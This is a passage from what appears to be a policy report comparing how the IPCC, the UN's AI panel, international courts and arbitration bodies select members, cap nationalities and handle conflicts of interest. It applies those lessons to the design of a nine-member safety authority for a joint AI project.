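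Whether the gap matters depends on what the balance is for. A Kenyan scientist in London can still bring knowledge of Kenya to a chapter. But if the aim is to spread members' loyalties across countries, employer may matter as much as citizenship. Of the 59 authors who work in Britain, 28 are citizens of other countries. Thirteen authors work at Saudi institutions, including one at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five of the 13 are Saudi citizens. A nationality cap would not count the other eight as Saudi, though their employers could still press them to protect Saudi interests.

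Researchers cannot measure home-state bias among these authors the way they have among judges, because the authors write chapters together and do not vote individually on disputes between states. The figures show only who is selected, not whether the authors favour anyone afterwards.

### When Washington stopped nominating

In 2025 the Trump administration's decision not to nominate any authors tested how much the process depends on governments. Universities formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC to keep American experts involved. *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026) reported that the alliance nominated 282 people and the IPCC approved 63 US scientists. If all 63 were on the alliance's list, 22 percent of its nominees were approved, slightly above the average for all nominees.

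American institutions supplied 74 of 721 authors for the IPCC's previous assessment and 55 of 664 for the current one, so their share fell only from about 10 to 8 percent. An IPCC nominee has to persuade only the Bureau, and so does not need a government to campaign for them, as a candidate for the International Court of Justice does.

The government still had power over its own employees. Far fewer federal scientists put their names forward in 2025, because they felt they could no longer take part. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors in the previous assessment and has one in the current one, whom the IPCC lists as having retired in April 2025.

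A joint AI project should expect the same. Universities could nominate a researcher whom the home government disliked, but many people who know how to test frontier models work for national AI institutes or companies. Their employers could keep them from applying without breaking any rule on nominations. The project could help by guaranteeing members a post for some time after they leave, but it could not protect someone whose government threatened to withdraw a security clearance.

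### Forty names and one vote

The UN's panel on AI replaced government lists with an open call. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a body of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years and produce an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*, so fewer than one in 60 got a place.

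The UN's International Telecommunication Union, its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed the applications. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed a slate of 40 names. He had to look for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes. He could choose no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees.

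Governments had argued over how much say they should have in choosing the UN panel's members. A UN draft from June 2025 capped the number of members who could share a nationality, but not an affiliation, and required consideration of governments' nominations. The draft of 17 July dropped both provisions and capped the number with the same affiliation instead. The final text restored the nationality cap, kept the affiliation cap and provided for "due consideration" of nominations from member states. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for the developing countries, reports that those countries had wanted governments more involved in nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

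The phrase they settled on is hard to check, because the *FAQ* lists the selection criteria but does not rank the applicants or report how many of the 40 had a government behind them. An open call solves what the Strasbourg screeners call their blind spot, since a capable person can apply without a government's permission. But it gives the people who read the applications a lot of discretion, and outsiders cannot tell how they used it.

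The General Assembly approved the 40 panel members as a single slate on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to two with two abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. All 40 terms end on the same day in February 2029.

The Assembly had created the panel by consensus six months earlier, and it voted on the members only because the United States asked it to. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Inquirer reported that Washington also complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Two of the 40 members are American, so a state may oppose a body even when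 its own nationals sit on it.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised a possible conflict of interest. The UN's *Panel Members* lists him as a managing director at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding support from the other 39.

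Despite its drawbacks, a slate lets one person balance all the seats at once. Guterres could avoid the kind of accident by which Latin America lost a seat at the International Court of Justice. The 19 women and 21 men on his list come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States and one from each of the others.

An official choosing a slate of nine for a safety authority would have similar freedom. If 30 applicants passed a technical test, there would be more than 14 million ways to choose nine of them, and many would satisfy any reasonable rule on nationality. An official who believed that the danger from AI was exaggerated could pick nine people who met the rule and all shared that view. The selection effect would then come from the official instead of from governments. One safeguard would be to publish the names of everyone who passed, with reasons for the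 final choice. Another would be to draw the slate by lot from all the combinations that met the rules, so that the official could not favour one outlook.

### Advisers who do not hold the pen

The *International AI Safety Report* separates governments' nominees from the people who decide. World leaders commissioned it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. For the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel. The list of nominators includes China but not the United States.

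These advisers read a consolidated draft and give only technical feedback. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. He and an independent writing team of more than 30 people have full discretion over its content. They consider the advisers' comments and use those they find appropriate. A government's expert can therefore point out an error or a missing study, but the government cannot make the writers remove a finding it dislikes.

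The IPCC gives governments more power over the text than the UN's panel does. Scientists write the IPCC's chapters, but delegates must agree on each summary for policymakers line by line. The UN's panel has no such step, and the *FAQ* says that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Governments find it harder to disown a summary they negotiated than to ignore a report they had no part in.

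Keeping governments at a distance makes the choice of chair and writers more important. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the UN's panel, and two of the panel's other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, provide the report's secretariat. These people are well qualified, but a government comparing the two bodies' reports would get a less independent second opinion than it might expect.

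A safety authority could adopt the division of roles without relying on one chair. Each participating state could name an adviser, who would see the test results immediately and have a day to comment in writing. Nine independently chosen members would vote. More states could then join, each with its own adviser, without changing the number of votes.

### Employers behind the passports

Four of the 40 members of the UN's panel work mainly for American technology companies.

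| Member | Listed nationality | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce |

None of them counts as American under the nationality cap. The affiliation cap does not exclude them either, since each works for a different company. That cap stops any one company from having three members but would allow 20 companies to have two each.

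The same pattern appears at universities. Besides the two American citizens, members listed under Senegal, Latvia, Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis have posts at American universities. With Savarese, who is also a professor at Stanford, at least seven of the 40 work in the United States. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most the affiliation rule allows, although the panel has no Swiss national.

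In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written while the UN was negotiating, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wrote that industry professionals have unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks. But they recommended excluding from the main expert committee anyone who currently worked for a company or a government, or who earned significant consulting fees from one. Former employees could serve. Companies would advise through a separate council, and each working group could include up to three people with industry ties. A committee of states would approve the Secretary-General's slate.

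The UN requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, rather than excluding those who have them. Candidates must do this when they are nominated and throughout their term. The resolution does not specify who should examine these declarations or when a member must step aside. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the resolution also left the panel's working methods open, because governments could not agree on more detailed rules. At the IPCC, by contrast, the member states set the conflict-of-interest policy.

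*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticised the panel's July 2026 report for including no declarations of individual members' interests. The panel's report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. It also warned that developers conduct many safety assessments of their own systems, but relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Tucker and colleagues said that none of this proved industry had captured the panel. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

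Tucker and colleagues compared three ways of handling experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency puts them in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. The researchers wanted the UN's panel to publish its declarations and to have a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw. Publication and a committee work better together because journalists and rivals can check the declarations and the committee can act on what it finds.

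In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose work it assesses. After the investigation, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's investor is usually weaker than a salary from the company, and it does not show that anyone changed a finding. But disclosure rules that cover only a member's employer and shares would miss it. Members might also need to declare who funds their laboratories and institutes, since funding in AI research can often be traced to a few companies and their early investors.

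Neznamov's case shows how company and state influence can overlap. Ukraine objected to his links with a bank and with the Russian state, which are hard to separate because the state owns the bank. The overlap could be greater in a joint AI project, where the host government might have contracts with the company running the laboratory and want the same decision from the authority as the company does.

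### From describing a risk to stopping a run

A scientific report can present a disagreement without resolving it. The IPCC tells its authors to identify differing views that have significant scientific support and to explain the arguments for each. The UN panel's preliminary report noted that no member endorsed every point. One biased author among hundreds has a limited effect, especially when outside experts and then governments review the drafts. A safety authority, however, has to decide whether to stop or continue a training run even when its members disagree, and reviewers may not have time to catch a mistake before the run ends.

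Government approval also becomes far more dangerous. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 IPCC delegates failed for the sixth time to agree on when the seventh assessment's main reports should appear. On 4 December they settled the 2027 budget but again put off the timetable, according to Basu's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). Many richer countries, small island states and the poorest countries want the reports by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya, among others, have resisted, citing scientific rigour and the burden of reviews. IPCC authors can keep drafting during such a dispute, but requiring the same consensus to stop a training run would bring back the problem with the troika's vetoes.

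Conflicts of interest would also matter more on a safety authority. A Meta employee who helps write a UN report can soften a paragraph, but on the authority the same person might cast the deciding vote on a model their employer was helping to build. A member from a rival company would have a motive to oppose the model.

A complete ban on people from industry could still do harm by removing expertise. In the earlier example, one member who always votes to continue cuts the chance of stopping a dangerous run from 90 to 81 percent. A ban that kept that member out would do more harm than good if it also lowered everyone's 70 percent chance of recognising a danger by more than about six percentage points. With two such members, the threshold would be about 14 points.

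The project can avoid much of this trade-off by letting company engineers explain the model, answer questions and challenge the evaluators' methods without being members or having a vote. The authority could also recruit former employees who agreed not to return to a developer for a few years, though that condition would leave fewer candidates.

An open call is also slow. The UN took 140 days from opening applications to the Assembly's vote, and its panel had no urgent work waiting. An authority that lost two members during a training run could not spend five months replacing them, so it would need reserve candidates from enough nationalities and employers to fill a seat without upsetting the balance.

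## Regional seats, nationality caps and minimum voting requirements

When states vote on individual candidates instead of a single slate, a region can lose a seat by accident, as Latin America did at the ICJ in November 2026. States use four kinds of rules to protect regional balance, which differ in what they guarantee.

A nationality cap limits how many members may hold the same nationality, such as one at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and two on the UN's AI panel. A cap stops one country from dominating but doesn't guarantee any country a seat. Two people from the same country can stand for election as judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC). If both win the necessary majority, the Assembly of States Parties' *Procedure for the nomination and election of judges* gives a seat only to the one with more votes. The ICC's prosecutor and deputy prosecutors must also all have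 different nationalities. A safety authority could apply the same rule to its chair and chief evaluator.

Reserved regional seats guarantee each group of states a number of members. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 21 judges of the Law of the Sea Tribunal in Hamburg must include at least three from each of the UN's five regional groups. That settles 15 seats, and in 2009 the member states agreed how to divide the rest. Africa and Asia now have five each, Latin America and the Caribbean four, and Eastern Europe and the Western group three each. The last seat is open to Africa, Asia and the Western group. The International Law Commission, 34 experts who draft rules of international law for the UN, divides its seats similarly, with two that rotate between regions. All states vote on every region's candidates, but candidates compete mainly within their own group, so a region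 gets its seats however strong or weak its candidates are.

The UN calculates a "desirable range" for how many of a few thousand professional posts each country's nationals should hold. The range is only a target, so an appointment that takes a country outside it is still valid. The formula, which dates from the 1980s, gives 55 percent of the weight to a country's financial contribution, 40 percent to membership and 5 percent to population. Ranges suit a large staff better than a body of nine, where most countries' ranges would come to about one seat. A joint AI project could use ranges for its evaluators, though a formula based on financial contributions would favour the host.

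A minimum voting requirement makes each voter cast a set number of votes for candidates from under-represented groups. It guarantees those candidates votes but not seats, as *Minimum Voting Requirements in the ICC Judicial Elections* points out.

### One candidate for every seat

The governments in a region with two reserved seats can agree to nominate only two people. Other states still vote, but they have nobody else to choose. The region's governments have then in effect chosen the members themselves, perhaps by taking turns or trading favours.

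Elections to the ICC's smaller bodies can attract too few candidates for a contest. In 2024, states nominated only nine people for the nine seats on the committee that assesses candidates for judge, even after a two-week extension. According to the Assembly of States Parties (2024), its executive bureau recommended electing all nine without a ballot. In the same year, the ICC's budget committee had two African vacancies but only one African nominee, even after an extension.

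When a regional slate is uncontested, governments lose their main reason to nominate people whom most other states can accept. The risk would be greater in a joint AI project with nine or ten members, because a regional group might contain only two or three of them. If only one state in a group participated, it would in effect hold a permanent seat. The project could require each group to nominate two qualified people per reserved seat, and open the seat to every region if the group did not.

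### How the ICC calculates its minimums

The ICC has 18 judges and elects six of them every three years. Each state may vote for up to six candidates, and a candidate needs votes from two-thirds of the states voting to win. Each ballot must also include a minimum number of votes for certain kinds of candidates, depending on how many judges of each kind the court already has.

| Category | Minimum votes on each ballot |
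|---|---|
| List A (experts in criminal law) | 9 minus current judges from the list |
| List B (experts in international law) | 5 minus current judges from the list |
| Each regional group | 2 minus current judges from the group, plus 1 if the group has more than 16 member states |
| Each gender | 6 minus current judges of that gender |

"Current" judges are those staying in office and those elected in earlier rounds. If the result is zero or less, the requirement is already met.

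The rules then reduce the minimums where there are few candidates. If a region has fewer than twice as many candidates as its minimum, the minimum becomes half the number of candidates, rounded up. A region with one candidate has no minimum, since otherwise every state would have to vote for that person. A sliding scale does the same for gender. If only five women stand, for example, states need not vote for more than three. To avoid such reductions, the Assembly's president extends the nomination period by two weeks, up to three times, when a region or gender has fewer than two candidates for each required vote.

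A ballot is invalid if it misses any minimum or names more candidates than there are seats. A state that has met the minimums may leave its remaining votes unused.

After each round the president recalculates the minimums. If states can no longer meet all of them on one ballot, the regional and gender requirements lapse. They also lapse after four rounds, while the requirements for the two lists of expertise continue until the court has enough judges from each. After that, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out before each new round, as long as at least two candidates remain for every seat.

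### Two elections under the rule

For the most recent election, which ended by 1 December 2026, the Coalition for the ICC listed minimums of two votes for List A and one each for Africa, Asia-Pacific and the Western group. After three extensions of the nomination period, Asia-Pacific still had only one candidate, Yoshimitsu Yamauchi of Japan. Under the rules, a region with only one candidate loses its minimum. Asia-Pacific also lost its minimum in 2020, after a candidate withdrew, and none of the six judges elected that year came from the region.

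Yamauchi won in the first round anyway, as did candidates from Denmark, Switzerland, Spain and The Gambia, according to *Uluslararası Ceza Mahkemesi'ne 6 yeni yargıç seçildi*, by Turkey's Anadolu Ajansı news agency. These results met all the regional minimums, so the rule no longer helped any region when Njoki Ndung'u of Kenya won the last seat in the fourth round. She received 82 votes, according to Njaaga's *Njoki Ndung'u elected ICC judge after four rounds of voting*. Five of the six candidates left after the first round were African, so an African winner was likely.

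A minimum voting requirement helps each candidate less when more candidates share the required votes. If each ballot must include at least *m* votes for a group with *n* candidates, those candidates will on average appear on at least *m*/*n* of the ballots.

| Group and year | Required votes | Candidates | Average share of ballots guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific, 2023 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
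| Eastern Europe, 2023 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Western group, 2026 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Africa, 2026 | 1 | 6 | 17% |

In 2023, each state had to vote for at least two of the three Asia-Pacific candidates. States cast 114 valid ballots in the first round, so a winner needed a two-thirds majority of 76 votes. Two votes per ballot, divided evenly among the three candidates, would also have given each of them 76. The Assembly of States Parties' *Elected judges* (2023) reports 81 votes for Mongolia's Erdenebalsuren Damdin, 75 for South Korea's Keebong Paek and 73 for Samoa's Clarence Nelson. The total of 229 means that 113 states voted for exactly two of the three and one state voted for all of them. The rule very probably shaped those ballots, since few electorates would choose the same number so uniformly without it.

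Damdin's victory reduced the Asia-Pacific minimum to one vote, and in the next round Paek fell to 65 votes and Nelson to 58. Nelson had come within three votes of a nine-year term, largely because states were required to vote for candidates from his region. Paek won in the eleventh round, seven rounds after the requirement had lapsed. By then states had elected enough judges from both under-represented regions, though no rule required them to.

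The system is also complicated enough to cause mistakes. The Assembly of States Parties' *Election of the judges of the International Criminal Court* (2023), a guide for voters, set five minimums for the first ballot. Nine of the 123 ballots in that round were invalid. The four rounds with regional and gender minimums had 21 invalid ballots, compared with five in the seven rounds without them, although the results do not include the reasons. A safety authority could avoid most such errors by using an electronic ballot that rejected invalid choices before a state submitted them.

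Dropping the minimums after four rounds does not prevent deadlock, because candidates still need a two-thirds majority. The 2014 election took 22 rounds, and George notes that candidates from Hungary and Timor-Leste contested the last ten. An authority that counts empty seats as votes to continue should switch to a simple majority after a few rounds.

### What balance costs

Suppose twelve candidates are competing for the nine seats on a safety authority, and a screening panel has given each a score out of 100. The candidates come from eight countries, A to H, in three regions. Country A hosts the authority.

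| Region | Candidates' countries and scores |
|---|---|
| West | A 95, A 93, A 90, C 88, A 86, D 83, F 79 |
| East | B 91, B 85, E 81 |
| South | G 74, H 60 |

Each row of the next table shows the best nine that the rule allows.

| Rule | Mean score | Lowest score | Members from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 88.0 | 81 | 4 |
| At most two per country | 85.4 | 74 | 2 |
| At least two per region | 84.7 | 60 | 4 |
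| Both rules | 83.3 | 60 | 2 |

The two rules together reduce the mean by less than five points but the lowest score by 21. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how the host's nationals would vote. If all four always voted to continue, the authority would stop a dangerous run 17 percent of the time by the earlier calculation, compared with 65 percent if the cap limited them to two. If all four would vote honestly, the cap would only remove two good evaluators from the authority. A cap of one per country would not work here, because eight countries cannot fill nine seats.

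The regional minimum lowers the panel's scores mainly because the candidate from H scored only 60. With the cap already in place, the minimum replaces F's candidate, who scored 79, with H's, and the mean falls by 19/9, or about two points. If H's candidate had scored 78, the mean would have fallen by only a tenth of a point and the lowest score would have stayed at 74.

The loss in technical merit therefore depends on how many capable people each region can offer. If scores in a region are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the expected score of the second-best of *n* candidates is 100 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is 50 with three candidates, 82 with ten and 96 with fifty. Regional seats have little effect on the quality of a court, because every region has many senior lawyers, but some regions may have only a handful of people who have tested frontier AI models. Training evaluators there and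 paying for candidates to apply would reduce the loss more than any change to the voting rules.

Applying a minimum competence score before considering nationality limits the harm in the meantime. With a pass mark of 70, H's candidate is excluded, F's keeps the seat, and the lowest score among the members is 74. The South then has one member instead of two, so the project would have to decide beforehand what to do with a seat the region has no qualified candidate to fill. Leaving it empty would make it harder to stop a run. It would be better to give the seat to the best remaining candidate for one term, then offer it to the region again.

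The threshold helps only if some candidates fail it. All 12 candidates for the ICC passed their assessment in 2017, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ASP Committee*, so voters who cared about quality had to look at which six the assessors had rated as particularly well qualified. Scores are also imprecise, and a panel that could not reliably tell a 79 from a 74 would lose little by letting nationality decide between candidates with those scores.

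### What balance can add

Members with different training may know different things and make different mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each member recognises a real danger 70 percent of the time, but people from the same laboratory share a blind spot that makes them all miss the same fifth of dangers. Nine members from one laboratory would then stop a dangerous run 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if their mistakes were independent. Three members from each of three laboratories with unrelated blind spots would stop it 83 percent of the time. This small gain disappears if mixing the membership lowers each person's chance of recognising a danger from 70 to about 67 percent.

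Some experimental evidence suggests that members of mixed groups check one another more. Levine and colleagues had people in Singapore and Texas trade in simulated markets (*Ethnic Diversity Deflates Price Bubbles*, 2014). Prices in ethnically mixed markets were 58 percent closer to true values than prices in homogeneous ones. The researchers concluded that traders put too much trust in the decisions of people like themselves. Members of a safety authority who had all worked together might likewise accept a colleague's reading of a test too easily.

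*Unraveling the Effects of Cultural Diversity in Teams* (Stahl et al., 2010) combined 108 studies of more than 10,000 teams. Culturally mixed teams were more creative but had more conflict and less cohesion, and on average they performed about as well as others. Conflict would do more harm in an authority with only days to decide than in a team with months to resolve it.

Hong and Page (2004) built a mathematical model in which a randomly chosen, varied group of problem-solvers could outperform a group of the best individuals, because the best individuals tended to get stuck at the same point. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the result followed from the model's assumptions and had little bearing on real groups. The model also requires every member to be capable, which is another reason to apply the competence threshold first.

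None of these studies tested nationality in a technical body with the power to stop something. Nationality is also only an indirect measure of the differences that matter. A project that wants fewer shared blind spots should therefore balance members' training and former employers directly, and use nationality rules to limit loyalty to governments.

### Regional groups from the 1960s

The UN's regional groups took shape in the late 1950s and 1960s, as newly independent states joined and the organisation had to divide seats on its councils. They fit the politics of AI badly. In UN elections the United States counts as part of the Western group, along with Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Israel. China shares the Asia-Pacific group with Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore. These two groups contain most of the states with leading AI companies or essential parts of the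 chip industry.

Equal regional seats could fail to balance conflicting interests. A Japanese member could fill an Asia-Pacific seat and leave China without a national on the body. The regional groups also still divide Europe along Cold War lines, which gives the continent two sets of seats. After the 2026 election, eight of the ICC's 18 judges will be European, Anadolu Ajansı reported.

The old groups still have advantages. Every state already knows which one it belongs to. If states negotiated new groups, each would argue for the division that gave it the best chance of a seat. Regional seats also bring in countries that have no frontier laboratory but would suffer from a disaster. Members from these countries might be less tied to the project's commercial success than members from the host or its main suppliers, unless their governments depended on the host for computing power.

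A joint AI project could instead group its members by their stake in the work. The host and the states that share its profits might form one group, states with competing AI programmes might form another, and states with neither might form a third. If each group were limited to four of the nine seats, no group could stop a run by itself or keep one going when all the others voted to stop it. Opposed loyalties would then be more likely to cancel out.

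Such groups would need regular revision, because a state that built a large data centre or started its own programme would acquire new interests. A fixed category can lose its purpose, as happened with the ICC's formula. It gives an extra required vote to regional groups with more than 16 member states, but by 2023 all five groups had passed that number, so the adjustment no longer distinguished large groups from small ones.

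## Excluding nationals of the host state or of a party to the decision

Regional seats and nationality caps affect how many members a state has. A project can also use three kinds of rule to keep a state's nationals away from decisions in which that state has a stake. A membership bar keeps them off the body. Recusal lets them serve but makes them step aside from particular decisions. A bar on leading lets them vote but stops them from chairing the discussion or drafting the decision. People often confuse these rules, although the body loses very different amounts of expertise under each.

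### Panels of three

For a panel formed to settle a single dispute, barring someone from membership has the same effect as recusal. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, organises such panels for claims between foreign investors and states. Article 39 of its founding treaty, the Centre for International Law's *Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes* (1965), requires most of the arbitrators to come from countries other than the state in the dispute and the investor's home state. On the usual tribunal of three, at most one arbitrator can be a national of either country. If each side appointed a compatriot, they would break this rule, so ICSID's *Chapter II* (2024), part of its arbitration rules, requires a party to get the other side's consent before appointing a national of either country. The majority requirement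 does not apply if the parties agree on every arbitrator.

ICSID's rules are stricter when the parties do not choose the arbitrators themselves. If the tribunal has not been formed within 90 days, either party can ask the World Bank's president to appoint the remaining arbitrators, who may not be nationals of either country. The same ban applies to the three-person committees that can annul an award, which also exclude anyone whom either state has put on ICSID's list of arbitrators. States may list foreigners, so this second condition also excludes people who have a tie to one of the governments without being its nationals.

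At the WTO, a panel of three people, or five if the parties prefer, makes the first ruling in a dispute. Article 8.3 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* bars citizens of the parties and of third parties from the panel, unless the parties to the dispute agree otherwise. Third parties are other WTO members that join the proceedings because of a substantial interest. When a customs union is a party, the bar covers citizens of every country in it, so a complaint against the European Union rules out people from all 27 member states. Serving officials of governments not involved in the dispute may still sit on the panel.

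An exclusion this broad is tolerable in trade disputes because trade experts work in most countries, but in a small field it could rule out nearly everyone qualified. A government could also use it to disqualify one of its own citizens whose views it disliked, by declaring an interest in the dispute.

Members of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg may hear cases in which their own state is a party. Article 17 of the *Statute of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* gives them this right in both the full tribunal of 21 and its 11-member chamber for seabed disputes. But that chamber can form panels of three for particular disputes, and Article 36 bars nationals of the parties, and anyone in a party's service, from those panels.

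One justification for the difference is that a single partisan vote matters more on a smaller panel. If each of the other members is equally likely to vote either way, that vote decides the result half the time on a panel of three, about 25 percent of the time in the chamber of 11, and about 18 percent of the time in the full tribunal. For a safety authority of nine, the figure would be about 27 percent, closer to those of the bodies that let nationals vote.

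### A Tanzanian president and the cases against Tanzania

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has 11 judges but still recuses judges because of their nationality. Under Article 22 of the African Union's *Protocol to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights* (1998), a judge who is a national of a state that is party to a case "shall not hear the case". The rule has no exceptions and applies automatically, so nobody has to accuse a colleague of bias.

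Tanzania, which hosts the African Court in Arusha, has tested the rule most. The African Court's *Cases dashboard* lists it as the respondent in 156 of 389 applications, or 40 percent. The judges still chose a Tanzanian, Imani Aboud, as their president and unanimously re-elected her in 2023, according to allAfrica's *Justice Imani Aboud Re-Elected President of the African Court*. The African Court's judgment in Yusuph Hassani's case against Tanzania shows that ten other judges heard it without her. Later, as an ordinary member, she stepped aside from a case about Tanzania's 2020 elections. A host's national can therefore lead a body without deciding anything about the host, provided the body has enough other work.

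Recusal can leave too few judges to hear a case that involves many states. The African Court has eleven judges, no two of the same nationality, and needs seven to hear a case. A case against five states with judges on the court would therefore leave six, one too few.

The UN's human rights committees, which monitor compliance with the human rights treaties, have a less rigid system. Their chairs endorsed the *Addis Ababa guidelines* (2012), under which members may not take part in, attend or influence the examination of a complaint against their own state. When a committee reviews a state's report, a member with a conflict of interest may watch the public sessions but must stay out of the private deliberations. Members are supposed to report their own conflicts, and if they do not, the chair reminds them and the committee can act. The guidelines are only recommendations, and each committee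 decides whether to adopt them. The *Statement of the Committee against Torture* covers both the guidelines and amendments to that committee's own rules.

### Voting without leading

Some courts require a national of the state involved to sit on the case. At the European Court of Human Rights, panels always include a judge for the state the complaint is against. The Court of the European Free Trade Association has only three judges, one from each of its states. Larsson and colleagues note that all three sit in every case. A party there cannot object to a judge's nationality. Recusal would leave two judges, who might disagree.

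These courts can still limit what the national does. A practice direction of the European Court of Human Rights bars judges from presiding over a case that involves their own state, or deciding one alone. At the EU's Court of Justice, a reporting judge analyses the file for the other judges and drafts the decision, and under an unwritten rule the president does not choose one from the state whose conduct or law is at issue. Malenovský (2018), in *Le juge rapporteur*, explained while serving on the court that the reporting judge's view dominates the first phase of deliberations. But he warned against overestimating the role, because the reporting judge must follow the majority. The WTO appeals give some reason for such limits, since home-state bias there was clearest when the chair came from the defending state.

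### Bodies without the host's nationals

Permanent courts commonly accept nationals of the country where they sit. Pieter Kooijmans of the Netherlands served on the International Court of Justice in The Hague from 1997 to 2006, and Rüdiger Wolfrum of Germany presided over the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg from 2005 to 2008. A court to which every member state sends a judge necessarily has one from its host. These examples offer little reassurance about an AI project, because the host of an AI laboratory could lose a great deal from a vote to stop the laboratory's work, whereas the Netherlands usually gains nothing when the court in The Hague rules for one foreign state over another.

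The Kosovo Specialist Chambers are closer to a real membership bar. Kosovo's parliament created them in 2015 to try crimes from the late 1990s and 2000, mainly those alleged against former members of the Kosovo Liberation Army. They belong to Kosovo's legal system but sit in The Hague with international judges and prosecutors. One of the main reasons was fear that people in Kosovo would intimidate witnesses. The bar is tied to Kosovo, which has a stake in the trials, and not to the Netherlands, which hosts the court. In an AI project, the host state would usually also have the largest stake.

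Only custom prevents nationals of the Security Council's permanent members from becoming UN Secretary-General, but none of the nine Secretaries-General, from Norway's Trygve Lie to Portugal's António Guterres, has come from one of those states. The League of Nations had no such custom, and its first two Secretaries-General were British and French, although both countries had permanent seats on its Council. The UN custom needs little enforcement because each permanent member can veto a rival's national. It covers only the top post, and nationals of the permanent members have held many of the senior jobs below it. A joint AI project could similarly keep the host's national from becoming chair by requiring the main contributors to agree on the appointment, but any of them could then keep the post vacant by withholding agreement.

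### The nine members again

In a joint AI project, every partner state is in effect a party to every decision to stop a run, so under the African Court's rule all nine members would have to recuse themselves. If the rule removed only nationals of states with a large stake, the partners would argue about whose stake was large while the run continued. The project could instead recruit all nine from countries outside it, as the Kosovo Specialist Chambers recruit foreign judges. But many of those countries have few people who can evaluate frontier AI, and the partners might not trust experts from a rival country with details of the model.

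Excluding only the host's national is workable because everyone knows beforehand who will be missing. How well it works depends on what happens to that person's vote. In the next table, as before, each of the other members has a 70 percent chance of voting to stop a dangerous run and a 30 percent chance of voting to stop a safe one.

| The host's national | Votes needed to stop | Dangerous run stopped | Safe run stopped |
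|---|---|---|---|
| Always votes to continue | 5 | 81% | 6% |
| Steps aside, with no substitute | 5 | 81% | 6% |
| Steps aside, with no substitute | 4 | 94% | 19% |
| Gives way to an open-minded substitute | 5 | 90% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold to four makes up for the missing vote, but it makes false alarms about twice as likely as they are with nine open-minded members. Appointing a substitute avoids this, which is another reason to keep approved members in reserve.

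If all the training runs take place in one country, the member from that country would have to step aside from every important vote. Justice Aboud could still hear the cases against other states, but this member would have almost nothing left to decide. It would be more honest to give the host a non-voting adviser and all nine voting seats to other countries. Recusal makes more sense if the project trains models in several countries, because the excluded member would then change from run to run. The rules would have to cover cases where a single run uses data centres in three countries.

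Barring the host's national from leading the assessment of test results may matter more than barring them from voting. Suppose the host's national writes the assessment and always votes to continue, and two colleagues vote as the assessment recommends. The chance of stopping a dangerous run falls to 42 percent. Giving the vote to an open-minded substitute raises it only to 65 percent, because the two colleagues still follow the assessment. If someone impartial writes the assessment and the host's national keeps the vote, the chance rises to 81 percent, provided the two colleagues then judge for themselves. The authority would also lose little expertise, since the host's national could still question the evaluators and correct mistakes in the draft. The project should therefore bar the host's national from leading the assessment, whatever it decides about the vote.

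### Passports, homes and past employers

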